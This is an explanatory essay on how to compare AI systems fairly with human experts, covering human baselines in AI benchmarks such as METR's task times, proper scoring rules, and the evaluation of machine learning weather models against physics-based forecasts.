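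METR leaves failed attempts out of its task times and takes the geometric mean of the rest. Suppose two people finish a task in one hour and four hours, and a third gives up after six. The geometric mean of the two successes is √(1 × 4), or 2 hours, and their ordinary average is 2.5 hours. If the third person would have needed at least six hours, the average for all three is at least about 3.7 hours. In a note for METR (2026), one of the lead researchers estimates that ordinary averages would lengthen its task times by about 25%, and agrees that counting failures would lengthen them too. Longer task times would make the AI agents look better. The researcher also says that top engineers would be faster than METR's participants, so timing them instead would have the opposite effect.

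Some measures are extremely sensitive to how hard the human participants tried. The forum post *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes comparing an AI's success rate with the human success rate at each task length and defining the horizon as the length at which the two curves cross. The title of a related post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, gives the result for Claude Opus 4.5, presumably based on how METR's participants actually performed. If well-motivated people would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the model's horizon falls to 35.9 minutes. The projected date for reaching human level moves much less, from early to late 2026.

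The tools experts can use matter as much as their pay. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity test, and *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of skill at designing machine learning experiments, both restricted experts' use of AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build useful AI agents, allowed it.

| Benchmark | People | Time limit | AI help | Human figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
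| *ABC-Bench* | Biologists with a PhD or equivalent industry experience, at $200 per finished task | 5 hours | Banned, with screenshots to check | Mean score |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | 24 researchers, at least two per task | 120 hours, with 40 hours of computing | Banned for designing and interpreting experiments; an AI ran them | Best attempt on each task |
| *AppSci-Bench* | Two per task | About 4 hours | Allowed | Both attempts |

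The AppSci-Bench participants could use a coding assistant running Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agent they were compared with. Their scores therefore measure what a person can do with this model, much as the Oklahoma City forecasters' errors measured what people could do with MOS guidance. The ABC-Bench scores measure what biologists can do without AI. This makes the contrast cleaner, but working without AI is less common. Any ban on normal tools has this drawback. For example, a physician who looks things up and asks colleagues at work will probably do worse in a closed-book test.

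Experts also normally confer and revise at work. For example, a colleague may review a spreadsheet before it reaches a client, and a forecaster may update a forecast when new data arrive. A test that forbids conferring and revising measures individuals' first answers. In TasteVal, people and models received the results of each experiment before designing the next, so both could revise their approach.

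Finally, a baseline score from people working unaided should stay valid for years if the task stays the same, but a score from people with an AI assistant is out of date once a better assistant appears. Unaided scores are also getting harder to collect, and the people still willing to work without AI may no longer be typical. METR reported in February 2026 that wider AI adoption was causing selection effects in its study of developers' productivity.

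Reusing human scores from an older study saves money, but the old test may not match the new one. *CogArena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents based on psychology experiments, takes nearly all its human scores from published studies. Its pictures for one visual recognition task are probably easier than the photographs in the original study. People would likely beat the old human score on the new pictures, so the comparison makes AI agents look better than it should.

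### Average, median, best and pooled experts

Suppose three experts give probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 for an event, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.16. There are at least four ways to summarize the experts' performance.

| Reference | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Best expert | Lowest of the three scores | 0.01 |
| Pooled group | Score of the average forecast, 0.7 | 0.09 |
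| Average expert | Mean of the three scores | 0.11 |
| Median expert | Middle of the three scores | 0.16 |

An AI forecast of 0.68 would score 0.10. That would be better than the average expert and the median expert but worse than the pooled group, even though all three comparisons use the same three people answering the same question.

The pooled group's advantage over the average expert is a matter of algebra. If p̄ is the average of n forecasts and o is the outcome,

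(1/n) Σ (pᵢ − o)² = (p̄ − o)² + (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

The left side is the average expert's score. The first term on the right is the pooled group's score, and the second is the variance of the forecasts, here 0.02. Because a variance is never negative, the pooled group can't do worse than the average expert on the Brier score, and it does better whenever the experts disagree. If the event hadn't happened, the pooled group would have scored 0.49 and the average expert 0.51, again a difference of 0.02. But the two experts who said 0.6 would each have scored 0.36, better than the pooled group, so pooling doesn't guarantee a better score than every individual expert's.

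Voting has a similar effect on yes-or-no answers. If five people are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority answer is right 94% of the time. People tend to get the same questions wrong, so the gain is usually smaller. If they confer before answering, their mistakes become even less independent, although a good argument may also lead several of them to the right answer.

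SuperGLUE mixed the two kinds of human score. Most of its tasks used a majority vote, often of five people, but the human score of 80% on a task about word meanings is an average of individual scores between 79% and 82%. The best systems Declerck and colleagues list scored just under 78% on that task, close to a typical annotator's score. A majority vote might have raised the human score much further above theirs.

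An individual expert is the natural reference if the AI would replace one person's judgment. If the alternative to the AI is a panel or a forecasting team, the fair reference is the group's pooled forecast. Using a system that beats the group's average member but not its pooled forecast would make decisions worse.

### Choosing the best person afterwards

A claim that an AI beats even the best expert in a group compares it with a top score that is partly luck. If ten equally good experts each answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, their scores on a 100-question test will vary with a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If their mistakes are independent, the top scorer will average about 77%, or about 81% in a group of a hundred such experts. On a fresh set of questions, the winner's expected score is 70% again. An AI with a true accuracy of 75% is better than all of these experts,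 yet it would score lower than the best of the ten more often than not.

Real experts differ in ability, so the winner's score isn't all luck, but the effect of luck shrinks slowly as questions are added. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) compares a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event with one whose probabilities are 10% off. The worse forecaster has a 16% chance of winning over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. With many contestants, someone is quite likely to get lucky. In *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, Aldous (2019) simulated tournaments of about 100 questions and found that the winner is less likely than one would expect to be among the few best forecasters.

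Taking the best attempt separately on each task has the same problem. Jaffe and Sherburn do this, and so does *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of office work that uses the best of two or more human submissions as a "best junior-worker reference level". The resulting baseline combines different people's best attempts. With two equally able people per task, this raises the baseline by an average of about 0.56 of a standard deviation on each task. Adding tasks doesn't average this away, because the bias is always upward.

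In TasteVal, this puts the AI at a disadvantage because each model's figure averages six runs per task. The human reference still needed 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach a given score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The disadvantage makes the model's win more convincing, though it would also have made a loss less conclusive.

The word "best" can also be misleading when a study tests only a few experts. The better of two people drawn at random is, on average, only at the 67th percentile of their group, so beating that person doesn't show that a system can beat the best in the field.

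The remedy is to choose the best expert on one set of cases and score that person on another. Superforecasters meet this condition if they earned that status on earlier questions. The same precaution applies to AI, because a developer who runs ten versions and publishes the highest score is also selecting the best performer.

### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* what AI developers should disclose when testing models for dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. Each requirement has a minimum version and a full-credit version, and five of the requirements concern human baselines.

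| Subject | Minimum | Added for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications, including field of expertise | How the developer recruited them, and likely biases |
| Results | Summary statistics | Uncertainty, reasons for the choice of statistic, and differences between the human and AI tests |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | How the developer motivated people, and time spent on a typical question |
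| No human baseline | The reason | Supporting detail, such as the estimated cost |
| Substitute comparison | Another way to interpret the AI's score | Why it is suitable, and its main uncertainties |

The standard draws on a 2025 review by K. Wei and colleagues, *Model evaluations need rigorous and transparent human baselines*. McCaslin and colleagues cite it on recurring problems with human baselines. Samples are often small, testers sometimes shorten the human version of a test to save money, and some model reports include scores "above human average" without making clear who the humans were.

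A small sample of experts gives an imprecise estimate of the average expert's score. In a made-up example from the standard, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. An AI that scored 70% would beat the average of these 15 people, but the average for all such experts could easily be higher than 70%. Halving the width of the interval would take about 60 experts, and that many may be hard to find in a specialty like pathogen biology.

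STREAM covers only reporting. A developer could test three tired graduate students and still earn full credit by describing them exactly, though readers would at least know whom the AI had outperformed.

### The representative adult

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose using human performance to measure how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with all the cognitive capabilities that people have. Their framework, developed at Google DeepMind, divides cognition into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give people and AI systems the same tasks, instructions and tools, and report what percentage of the people each system outperforms on each faculty.

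Burnell and colleagues would recruit a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. They want participants who cover a wide range of human ability but have the knowledge adults normally need to get by. This seems a sensible choice for their question.

A representative sample of adults can't support a claim about experts, because it contains almost none. If one adult in 10,000 is a specialist in some field, a sample of 1,000 adults has about a 10% chance of including even one. A system could reach the 99th percentile on the specialists' own task and still be worse than every specialist, because the specialists could all be among the roughly 100 adults in 10,000 who outperform it. Burnell and colleagues also caution that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample is likely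 to capture the full scope of human capabilities.

The framework is also stricter than "human-level" suggests. Few people are above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be. Abilities tend to be correlated, so the true share is higher, but the typical adult would still fail.

### Whether expensive baselines are worth it

Expert time costs far more than computing. In TasteVal, the average human run cost $9,123, including salary, while a run by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282. If each of the 24 experts made one run, the human runs cost about $220,000 for eight tasks. A METR researcher calls baselining "super expensive", and by January 2026 METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and used estimates for the other 26 (METR, 2026).

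Models also improve while testers are still recruiting experts, so if a human baseline takes a year to collect, the comparison may already be settled by the time the baseline is ready. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described its newly expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models already succeeded on most of them.

*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, has a more principled reason for omitting a human baseline. A human pass rate would depend on the modelers' experience, how much time they had and whether anyone reviewed their work, and there is no standard for any of these. The pass mark is instead based on what the work requires.

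This last argument is sound for a claim that an AI meets a professional standard. It doesn't support a claim that the AI outperforms professionals, because they may meet the standard nearly always or hardly ever. AI systems have no standard test conditions either. Their scores, like people's, depend on time limits, tools and the number of attempts, so testers choose settings and state them.

Comparing many models with the same experts lowers the cost per model. Jaffe and Sherburn did this with 20 models, which brings the human cost down to about $11,000 per model, and later models can use the same baseline as long as the tasks stay secret. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want evaluators to test people and AI working together, which costs even more. They suggest shared testing platforms and a tiered system, with cheap automated tests for most versions and human participants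 mainly for systems close to deployment. AI models that imitate human participants could help with early screening, but Kulveit and colleagues don't accept them as a substitute for people, partly because these models probably underrepresent fatigue and bias.

The precision a baseline needs depends on the claim. METR is mainly interested in how fast time horizons grow. If every human time is too long by the same factor, the horizons are too long by that factor, but their growth rate doesn't change. Suppose true insiders are five times as fast as METR's contractors on all its tasks, as they were on the repository problem, of the four, with the smallest gap. A horizon of five hours would then be one hour of an insider's time. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling about every seven months, AI would reach any given level about 16 months later than the contractors' times suggest. The growth rate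 could also be wrong if the error differs between short and long tasks, and METR's researcher passes on a colleague's worry that mistaken estimates for long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

A cheap human baseline is enough when the gap between model and expert performance is very large. STREAM lets developers skip human testing altogether if weaker models have already scored far above experts. Expensive baselines are most useful when models and experts have similar scores.

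## Choosing a score that treats both sides alike

Even after testers have settled on a reference and measured the experts, their choice of score can decide who wins. Some scores reward forecasters for misreporting what they believe. Others give the AI system an advantage because its developers trained it to do well on that score.

### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability p and announces q. The Brier score will be (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't, so the forecaster expects a score of

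p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the announcement, and (q − p)² is smallest when q equals p, so honesty is the only best strategy. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls such a score strictly proper. If other strategies can tie with honesty but not beat it, the score is proper but not strictly proper.

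Absolute error looks like a harmless alternative, but its expected value is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q

which is a straight line in q. When p is below one half, the line rises with q, so the best announcement is 0. When p is above one half, the best announcement is 1. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) set this result as an exercise. A forecaster who believes rain has a 30% chance expects an absolute error of 0.42 from saying so and 0.30 from saying "zero". On the Brier score the same two announcements earn 0.21 and 0.30. If testers used absolute error, a system that rounded every probability to 0 or 1 would beat an expert who had the same information and reported it honestly. Absolute error also brings back Finley's problem, since the best forecast of a rare tornado is again "never".

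Small adjustments can make the scores used in real contests improper. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) examines a Brier score weighted by forecasters' rate of participation, and proves that it sometimes rewards people for exaggerating accurate probabilities. In its example, a proper version of the rule gives honest forecasts 0.154 and exaggerated ones 0.160, where lower is better, but the weighted version favors the exaggerated ones. The paper also considers whether the Good Judgment Project, the team that identified the first superforecasters, could have exploited such a rule. It concludes that the team would still have won its tournament without a 10% to 20% advantage from doing so.

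Skill scores have a similar flaw. Gneiting and Raftery warn that they are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. Suppose the reference forecast is 0.1, the forecaster believes 0.3, and the tester calculates skill separately for each case. The reference's Brier score is 0.81 if the event happens and 0.01 if it doesn't. Because the forecaster's score is divided by the reference's, an error lowers skill far more when the event doesn't happen. The forecaster's expected skill is therefore −5.5 for reporting 0.3 but 0.63 for reporting 0.005. The tester can largely avoid this problem by averaging each side's scores over all the cases before dividing. With many independent forecasts, the gain from misreporting then becomes negligible.

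The true probability is the best forecast under every proper score, but two proper scores can rank a pair of wrong forecasts differently. *The problem with the Brier score* gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.1 and two forecasters who say 0 and 0.25. Their expected Brier scores are 0.100 and 0.1125, and lower is better, so the forecaster who called the event impossible wins. The logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper, is the negative logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Its penalty is infinite if a forecaster calls an event impossible and it happens. Even if the first forecaster had said 0.01, the logarithmic score would favor 0.25, by 0.40 to 0.47, while the Brier score would still favor the lower forecast. Someone who insures against rare disasters would probably want the logarithmic ranking. Testers should choose between the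 two scores before seeing the results.

### What a single-number forecast aims at

Many forecasts are single numbers, such as "5 mm of rain", and propriety doesn't apply to them directly. A forecaster with a distribution in mind must pick one number to represent it, and the best choice depends on the score.

Suppose the forecaster gives a 60% chance of no rain, a 25% chance of 5 mm and a 15% chance of 25 mm. The mean is 5 mm, the median is 0 mm and the 90th percentile is 25 mm. Forecasting the mean gives the lowest expected squared error, forecasting the median gives the lowest expected absolute error, and forecasting the 90th percentile gives the lowest expected quantile loss at the 90% level. That quantile loss is 0.9 for every millimetre the forecast is too low and 0.1 for every millimetre it is too high.

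| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected absolute error | Expected quantile loss (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, 5 mm | **75** | 6 | 3.0 |
| Median, 0 mm | 100 | **5** | 4.5 |
| 90th percentile, 25 mm | 475 | 20 | **2.0** |

Three forecasters with identical beliefs could issue these three numbers, and a tester could make any of them the winner.

A badly matched score can even rank an ignorant forecaster above an informed one. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) compares three forecasters on 100,000 simulated daily values of a volatile asset. A "statistician" knew the process that generated the data and forecast its true mean each day, an "optimist" always forecast 5, and a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had clearly the lowest squared error, but the pessimist had the lowest absolute error, at 0.96 against the statistician's 0.97, and the optimist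 had the lowest error relative to the forecast. If the statistician had known that absolute error would be the score, they could have forecast the median and scored 0.86. Gneiting therefore argues that whoever asks for a forecast must either announce the score in advance or say which feature of the distribution they want.

Gneiting and colleagues show the same effect with forecasts that contain identical information. They simulated 10,000 cases in which a hidden "weather state" between 0 and 10 determines the distribution of the outcome. One series of forecasts is the state itself, and the other three are the mean, median and 90th percentile of the outcome given that state. Each series rises whenever the others do, so anyone who knew the relationship could convert one into another. The last column shows the potential CRPS, which is computed after recalibrating each series.

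| Forecast | Root mean squared error | Mean absolute error | Quantile loss (90%) | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather state | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
| Mean | **7.58** | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median | 7.75 | **5.00** | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90th percentile | 12.46 | 9.79 | **1.43** | 3.52 |

They then used the same four series to predict the square of the outcome. The 90th percentile scored best on all three conventional scores, only because its values were the largest. The potential CRPS was again equal for all four.

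### Smooth averages and misplaced storms

Announcing the score in advance works well in a contest between people, but less well between a machine learning weather model and a physics-based one, because only the machine learning developers can train directly on that score. They have usually trained on squared error, which testers then use to compare the models.

A single physics-based run therefore describes one possible state of the atmosphere, with storms of realistic strength in specific places, while a model trained on squared error learns to forecast something closer to the average of all the possible states, which is smoother than any of them.

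Imagine a map divided into squares, with 10 mm of rain in one square and none elsewhere.

| Forecast | Total squared error | Total absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mm in the neighboring square | 200 | 20 |
| No rain anywhere | 100 | 10 |
| 2.5 mm in each of four squares, including the right one | 75 | 15 |

The forecast with a realistic storm has the worst error on both measures. Both penalize it once for missing the rain where it fell and again for predicting rain where none fell, which meteorologists call the double penalty. ECMWF's *Verifying high-resolution forecasts* argues that a forecast that puts the storm slightly out of place is still more valuable than one with no storm. Of the three forecasts, a patch of drizzle four squares wide has the lowest squared error, although nothing like it occurred.

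The penalty grows steeply as weather features get smaller, because a 50 km shift hardly moves a continent-wide wave but can move a thunderstorm completely off its true position. According to the formula in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), the shift produces over a thousand times as much squared error for a thunderstorm-sized pattern as for a planetary wave of equal strength.

Squared error rewards smoothing for the same reason it rewards mixing persistence with climatology. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) shows that the error is lowest when the forecast's standard deviation is ρ times that of the real weather, where ρ is the forecast's correlation with the outcome. As with persistence, damping a forecast that has a correlation of 0.5 cuts its squared error by a quarter without adding any information.

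The effect on real models is large. Subich and colleagues studied GraphCast, Google DeepMind's 2023 machine learning model. In its five-day forecasts, features with wavelengths below about 1,250 km had lost at least a quarter of their energy. The researchers then briefly retrained the model with a loss function that scores the strength of features separately from their position, which improved the effective resolution to about 160 km. Both versions placed Hurricane Ian within about 125 km of its true position five days ahead, but the original made the storm unrealistically weak, which would matter to someone planning an evacuation.

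A comparison on raw squared error can't show whether a model wins because it has better information or because its forecasts are smoothed in a way that lowers the error. GraphCast's developers also compared it with physics-based models after blurring the forecasts optimally, and concluded that smoothing alone couldn't explain its advantage.

### Potential CRPS, step by step

The potential CRPS, which Gneiting and colleagues proposed, gives both sides the same correction and then scores the corrected forecasts. It has three steps.

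1. For one model, place, variable and forecast range, collect every pair of forecast and outcome in the test period.
2. Turn each single-number forecast into a probability distribution by isotonic distributional regression. This method finds the distributions with the lowest average CRPS, subject to one rule: a higher forecast can't lead to a lower distribution.
3. Average the CRPS of these distributions, repeat the procedure for the other model, and compare.

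Four days of temperatures are enough to do the calculation by hand. In the table, the forecasts run from lowest to highest.

| Forecast | Outcome | Corrected chance of more than 14°C | Corrected forecast | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10°C | 11°C | 0 | 11°C for certain | 0 |
| 12°C | 15°C | 0.5 | 13°C or 15°C, equally likely | 0.5 |
| 14°C | 13°C | 0.5 | 13°C or 15°C, equally likely | 0.5 |
| 16°C | 18°C | 1 | 18°C for certain | 0 |

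The temperature exceeded 14°C on the second and fourth days, so the outcomes in order are 0, 1, 0, 1. The chance of exceeding 14°C isn't allowed to fall as the forecast rises, so the method replaces the 1 and 0 on the second and third days with their average, 0.5. Doing this for every threshold produces the corrected distributions. The potential CRPS is the mean of the last column, 0.25°C, while the raw forecasts had a mean absolute error of 1.75°C.

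If every forecast had been 20 degrees colder, the mean absolute error would have been 21.25°C, but the potential CRPS would still have been 0.25°C because it depends only on the order of the forecasts. It therefore measures potential information, meaning how well someone could forecast if they knew how the model's numbers usually relate to the weather. It removes any advantage gained only by choosing the mean over the median, or by damping every forecast by the same factor.

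A result of 0.25°C from four days is also far too optimistic, because the correction is tested on the same outcomes used to fit it. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) accepts this kind of fitting for diagnosis but requires independent data to evaluate a correction intended for use. Gneiting and colleagues had about 730 cases at each location, which leaves much less room for overfitting, and they recommend samples of hundreds to a few thousand. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, checked for this problem by fitting the correction on 2018–2019 and testing it on 2020, using a version of the score weighted toward extremes. At the thresholds for the lowest and highest 1% of values, the ranking of the two models they tried was largely unchanged.

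A second check supports using potential CRPS to estimate what a finished forecasting product could achieve. The potential CRPS of HRES, ECMWF's single physics-based run, was close to the actual CRPS of ECMWF's full ensemble at most locations, though the estimate was slightly too favorable one day ahead and too unfavorable at seven and ten days. On the 2020 test data, GraphCast had a better potential CRPS than HRES for surface pressure, temperature and wind at every range from one to ten days, when both started from the same analysis and the testers scored them against it.

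The potential CRPS doesn't penalize a model for always being 20 degrees too cold, though such a model would be useless to anyone who took its forecasts at face value. It also treats each place, variable and forecast range separately, so it can't detect a forecast map whose winds don't fit its pressures, or a storm that jumps implausibly from one hour to the next. Gneiting and colleagues consider a score announced in advance better in principle, and propose the potential CRPS for cases where such a score would put the competitors on unequal terms.

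### Lagged ensembles

Brenowitz, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Probabilistic Benchmark for AI Weather Models*, had already proposed another way to turn single forecasts into probabilities. They take nine runs of one model, started 12 hours apart, and combine their predictions for the same moment into a "lagged ensemble". The starting times extend two days either side of a nominal one. They build such an ensemble for every model and compare the models' CRPS. The method needs only an archive of past forecasts and has no settings to tune for individual models.

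GraphCast and Huawei's Pangu-Weather both had lower root mean squared error than HRES for single runs in 2018, and GraphCast's lead grew with forecast range. The three were virtually tied when scored as lagged ensembles. Pangu-Weather had the best CRPS at many ranges for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather patterns.

Brenowitz and colleagues traced the difference to training. Developers often train a model to minimise error over several steps, so that its forecasts stay accurate for days. The researchers trained versions of another machine learning model on 1 to 11 six-hour steps. More steps greatly reduced the error of single runs but improved the CRPS much less, because the runs in each ensemble became too similar. By contrast, the retrained GraphCast of Subich and colleagues produced lagged ensembles with a better CRPS than the original's,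 but with little change in the error of the ensemble average.

Four of the method's nine runs start after the nominal starting time, so nobody could issue such a forecast in practice. Gneiting and colleagues point out that this makes the scores clearly better than those of ECMWF's real ensemble, whereas the potential CRPS uses only forecasts of the stated range. Brenowitz and colleagues accept that the nine runs aren't interchangeable and that the benchmark may be unfair to models designed to produce ensembles directly.

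But lagged ensembles do correct something that the potential CRPS can't. Suppose half the variance of the weather is predictable at some range, and a perfect physics-based model gets that half right and fills in the rest at random. A single run has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and the average of many runs has a correlation of about 0.71. The squared errors, as a fraction of the variance, are then:

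| Forecast | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Single run, as issued | 1.00 |
| Single run, optimally damped | 0.75 |
| Average of many runs | 0.50 |

Recalibration closes only half the gap between a single run and the average, because it can shrink the random part of a run but can't average it out across runs. If the values are normally distributed, the single run's potential CRPS is about 22% worse than the average's. A machine learning model that had learned to forecast the average would keep that advantage over a single run of a perfect physics-based model. Once nothing is predictable, a single run's mean squared error before recalibration is twice the average's, which gives the factor of √2 in root mean squared error that Brenowitz and colleagues cite.

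This may help explain why GraphCast beats HRES on the potential CRPS but not in lagged ensembles, although the two studies also differ in their years, variables and truth data. The potential CRPS better measures how much a user could learn from one model's single forecast. Lagged ensembles are more relevant to which model would make the better ensemble, and scoring the real ensembles, where they exist, is better still.

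### Splitting a score into three parts

Recalibration also helps to explain why one forecaster beats another. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, use a standard formula:

average score = uncertainty − discrimination + miscalibration

Uncertainty is the score of a constant forecast equal to the average outcome, so it is the same for every forecaster tested on the same cases. Discrimination is how much better the forecaster's recalibrated forecasts score than that constant forecast. Miscalibration is how much worse the original forecasts score than the recalibrated ones.

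Suppose it rains on 8 of 20 days, and experts and an AI system each sort the days into ten "likely" and ten "unlikely" ones. The experts forecast a 0.9 chance of rain on their likely days, and it rains on 7 of them. They forecast 0.4 on their unlikely days, and it rains on 1. The AI forecasts 0.8 on its likely days, and it rains on 6 of them. It forecasts 0.4 on its unlikely days, and it rains on 2. A forecaster who gave the overall frequency of 0.4 every day would have a Brier score of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, which is the uncertainty.

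Recalibration replaces the experts' 0.9 and 0.4 with the observed frequencies, 0.7 and 0.1. Their Brier score would then be the average of 0.7 × 0.3 and 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.15. Discrimination is 0.24 − 0.15, or 0.09. The original forecasts score 0.215, so miscalibration is 0.215 − 0.15, or 0.065. The same calculation gives the AI's values in the table.

| | Uncertainty | Discrimination | Miscalibration | Brier score | Brier score after recalibration |
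|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.065 | 0.215 | 0.15 |
| AI | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The AI is better calibrated, but the experts are much better at telling wet days from dry ones. The AI's forecasts, as issued, are no better than climatology.

Real forecasters use many different probabilities, so a tester can't count outcomes for each one. Testers traditionally grouped the forecasts into bins such as 0–10% and 10–20%, but small changes to the bins could change the result considerably. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) replaces the bins with the averaging procedure from the temperature example, which has no settings to choose and works with any proper score. The potential CRPS reflects only discrimination, since recalibration has already set miscalibration to zero. Two models can therefore have the same potential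 CRPS even if the forecasts they issue differ greatly, which matters for record-breaking weather.

### Recalibrating only one side

In the rain example, the experts beat the AI 0.215 to 0.24 if both sides use their original forecasts, and 0.15 to 0.20 if both are recalibrated. If the tester recalibrates only the AI, the AI wins 0.20 to 0.215, because the correction removes its miscalibration and leaves the experts' in place.

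Correction can improve both sides of a comparison between weather models. In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts* (2025), researchers at Australia's Bureau of Meteorology applied the bureau's existing correction system to ECMWF's machine learning model without changing any settings. Accuracy improved by about as much as it did for physics-based forecasts. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared ECMWF's physics-based and machine learning ensembles for wind speed and found that post-processing "drastically changes the picture".

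Training can have the same effect as a one-sided correction. A model trained on squared error has in effect already received the best correction for that score, so using it to compare the model's raw output with a raw physics-based run favors the model.

Whether it is unfair to recalibrate only one side's forecasts depends on the claim. If the claim is that the AI has better information, both sides need the same correction, fitted in the same way. If the claim is that a finished product would serve users better than the forecasts they now receive, the AI's developers may include any correction they fitted on earlier cases. The experts' forecasts should then be the ones users actually receive, including any correction already in use. Fitting a correction for one side on the test outcomes is unfair under either claim.

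A human expert who has made only 30 forecasts has too short a record for a reliable correction. Testers could pool the records of similar experts, or use a simpler correction with a single adjustable number, such as one that moves every probability toward the average by the same proportion. If neither is possible, they can publish the AI's score both with and without its correction. If the AI leads only with the correction, its lead may come from its longer record of past errors, and experts with as long a record might have matched it.

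## Matching cases, information and truth

A comparison is unfair if one side forecast easier storms or had later observations, even if both sides are scored and corrected the same way. The data used as truth can also favor one side.

### Matched samples

Meteorologists call a comparison homogeneous, or matched, if it scores every competitor on the same cases at the same lead times (how far ahead each forecast reaches). Without matching, the weaker system can win by skipping hard cases. For example, a season might have 60 easy and 40 hard hurricane forecasts. System A issues all 100. System B is worse on both kinds, but it could still get the better average score because it fails to deliver 30 of the hard ones.

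| | Easy cases | Hard cases | Average error, all forecasts issued | Average error, 70 shared cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 60, average error 50 miles | 40, average error 150 miles | 90 miles | 64 miles |
| System B | 60, average error 60 miles | 10, average error 180 miles | 77 miles | 77 miles |

B's error is 14% lower on the forecasts each side issued, but 20% higher on the cases both sides forecast. This can happen without any cheating, because forecasts tend to be missing for difficult cases. Matching also has a drawback, since the 70 shared cases include only 10 of the 40 hard ones and so provide little evidence about the storms that matter most.

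The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) publishes only matched comparisons. Cangialosi and colleagues explain that a forecast counts only if the final best track shows a tropical cyclone at both the starting time and the target time. A model enters the yearly comparison only if it was available at least two-thirds of the time at every lead time, since a model that rarely ran would shrink the sample for all the others. In 2025 Google DeepMind's hurricane model became available after the season had started, so the comparison excluded the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific. When the NHC repeated the Pacific comparison without that model, the official forecasts performed about as well against the remaining models as they had before.

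Testers can fill in a missing forecast instead of dropping the case. ECMWF's HRES runs that start at 06 and 18 UTC stop after 3.75 days. *Validating Deep Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events* (2024) extended them with the run that had started six hours earlier, and acknowledged that this might disadvantage HRES. A third option is to count a missing forecast as a failure, which suits a buyer who needs a forecast every day. All three rules are defensible, so testers need to pick one before they see any scores.

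When two systems have each been compared with a third on different cases, their errors can't be compared directly with each other. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) tested a neural network ensemble that uses NHC forecasters' written discussions as input. For winds 24 hours ahead, the official forecast had an average error of 7.69 knots against the ensemble's 8.97, on 1,078 cases. A regional hurricane model had an error of 10.07 knots against the ensemble's 9.30, on 600 cases. The 7.69 and 10.07 come from different sets of forecasts, and the ensemble's higher error on the 600 cases suggests that those were harder.

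Filters on which cases are scored need the same care. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares AI ensembles with ECMWF's ensemble on tropical cyclone positions. The score uses only the ensemble members in which a tracking program can find the storm. A storm was included only if every model had at least 10 such members at five or more shared lead times, which left 41 of the 53 storms of 2025. FGN, the Google model behind WeatherNext 2, beat ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of those 41 storms.

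This score doesn't penalize an ensemble for members that lose the storm, so Chalumeau and colleagues also report how often members kept it. Over all 53 storms, the rate was 79% for FGN and 66% for ECMWF's ensemble. The missing penalty mostly helped ECMWF's ensemble, so it probably doesn't explain FGN's lead.

### Equal information

A reanalysis such as ERA5 can use observations that arrived after a real forecast would have gone out. ERA5's estimate of the atmosphere at 00 UTC uses observations made up to 09 UTC, while the operational analysis behind HRES uses observations only up to 03 UTC. *WeatherBench 2* reports that HRES forecasts reach users 5.75 to 7 hours after their nominal starting time. A machine learning model that starts from ERA5 at 00 UTC therefore benefits from observations made at least two hours after the HRES forecast was public, which no operational forecaster could have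 used.

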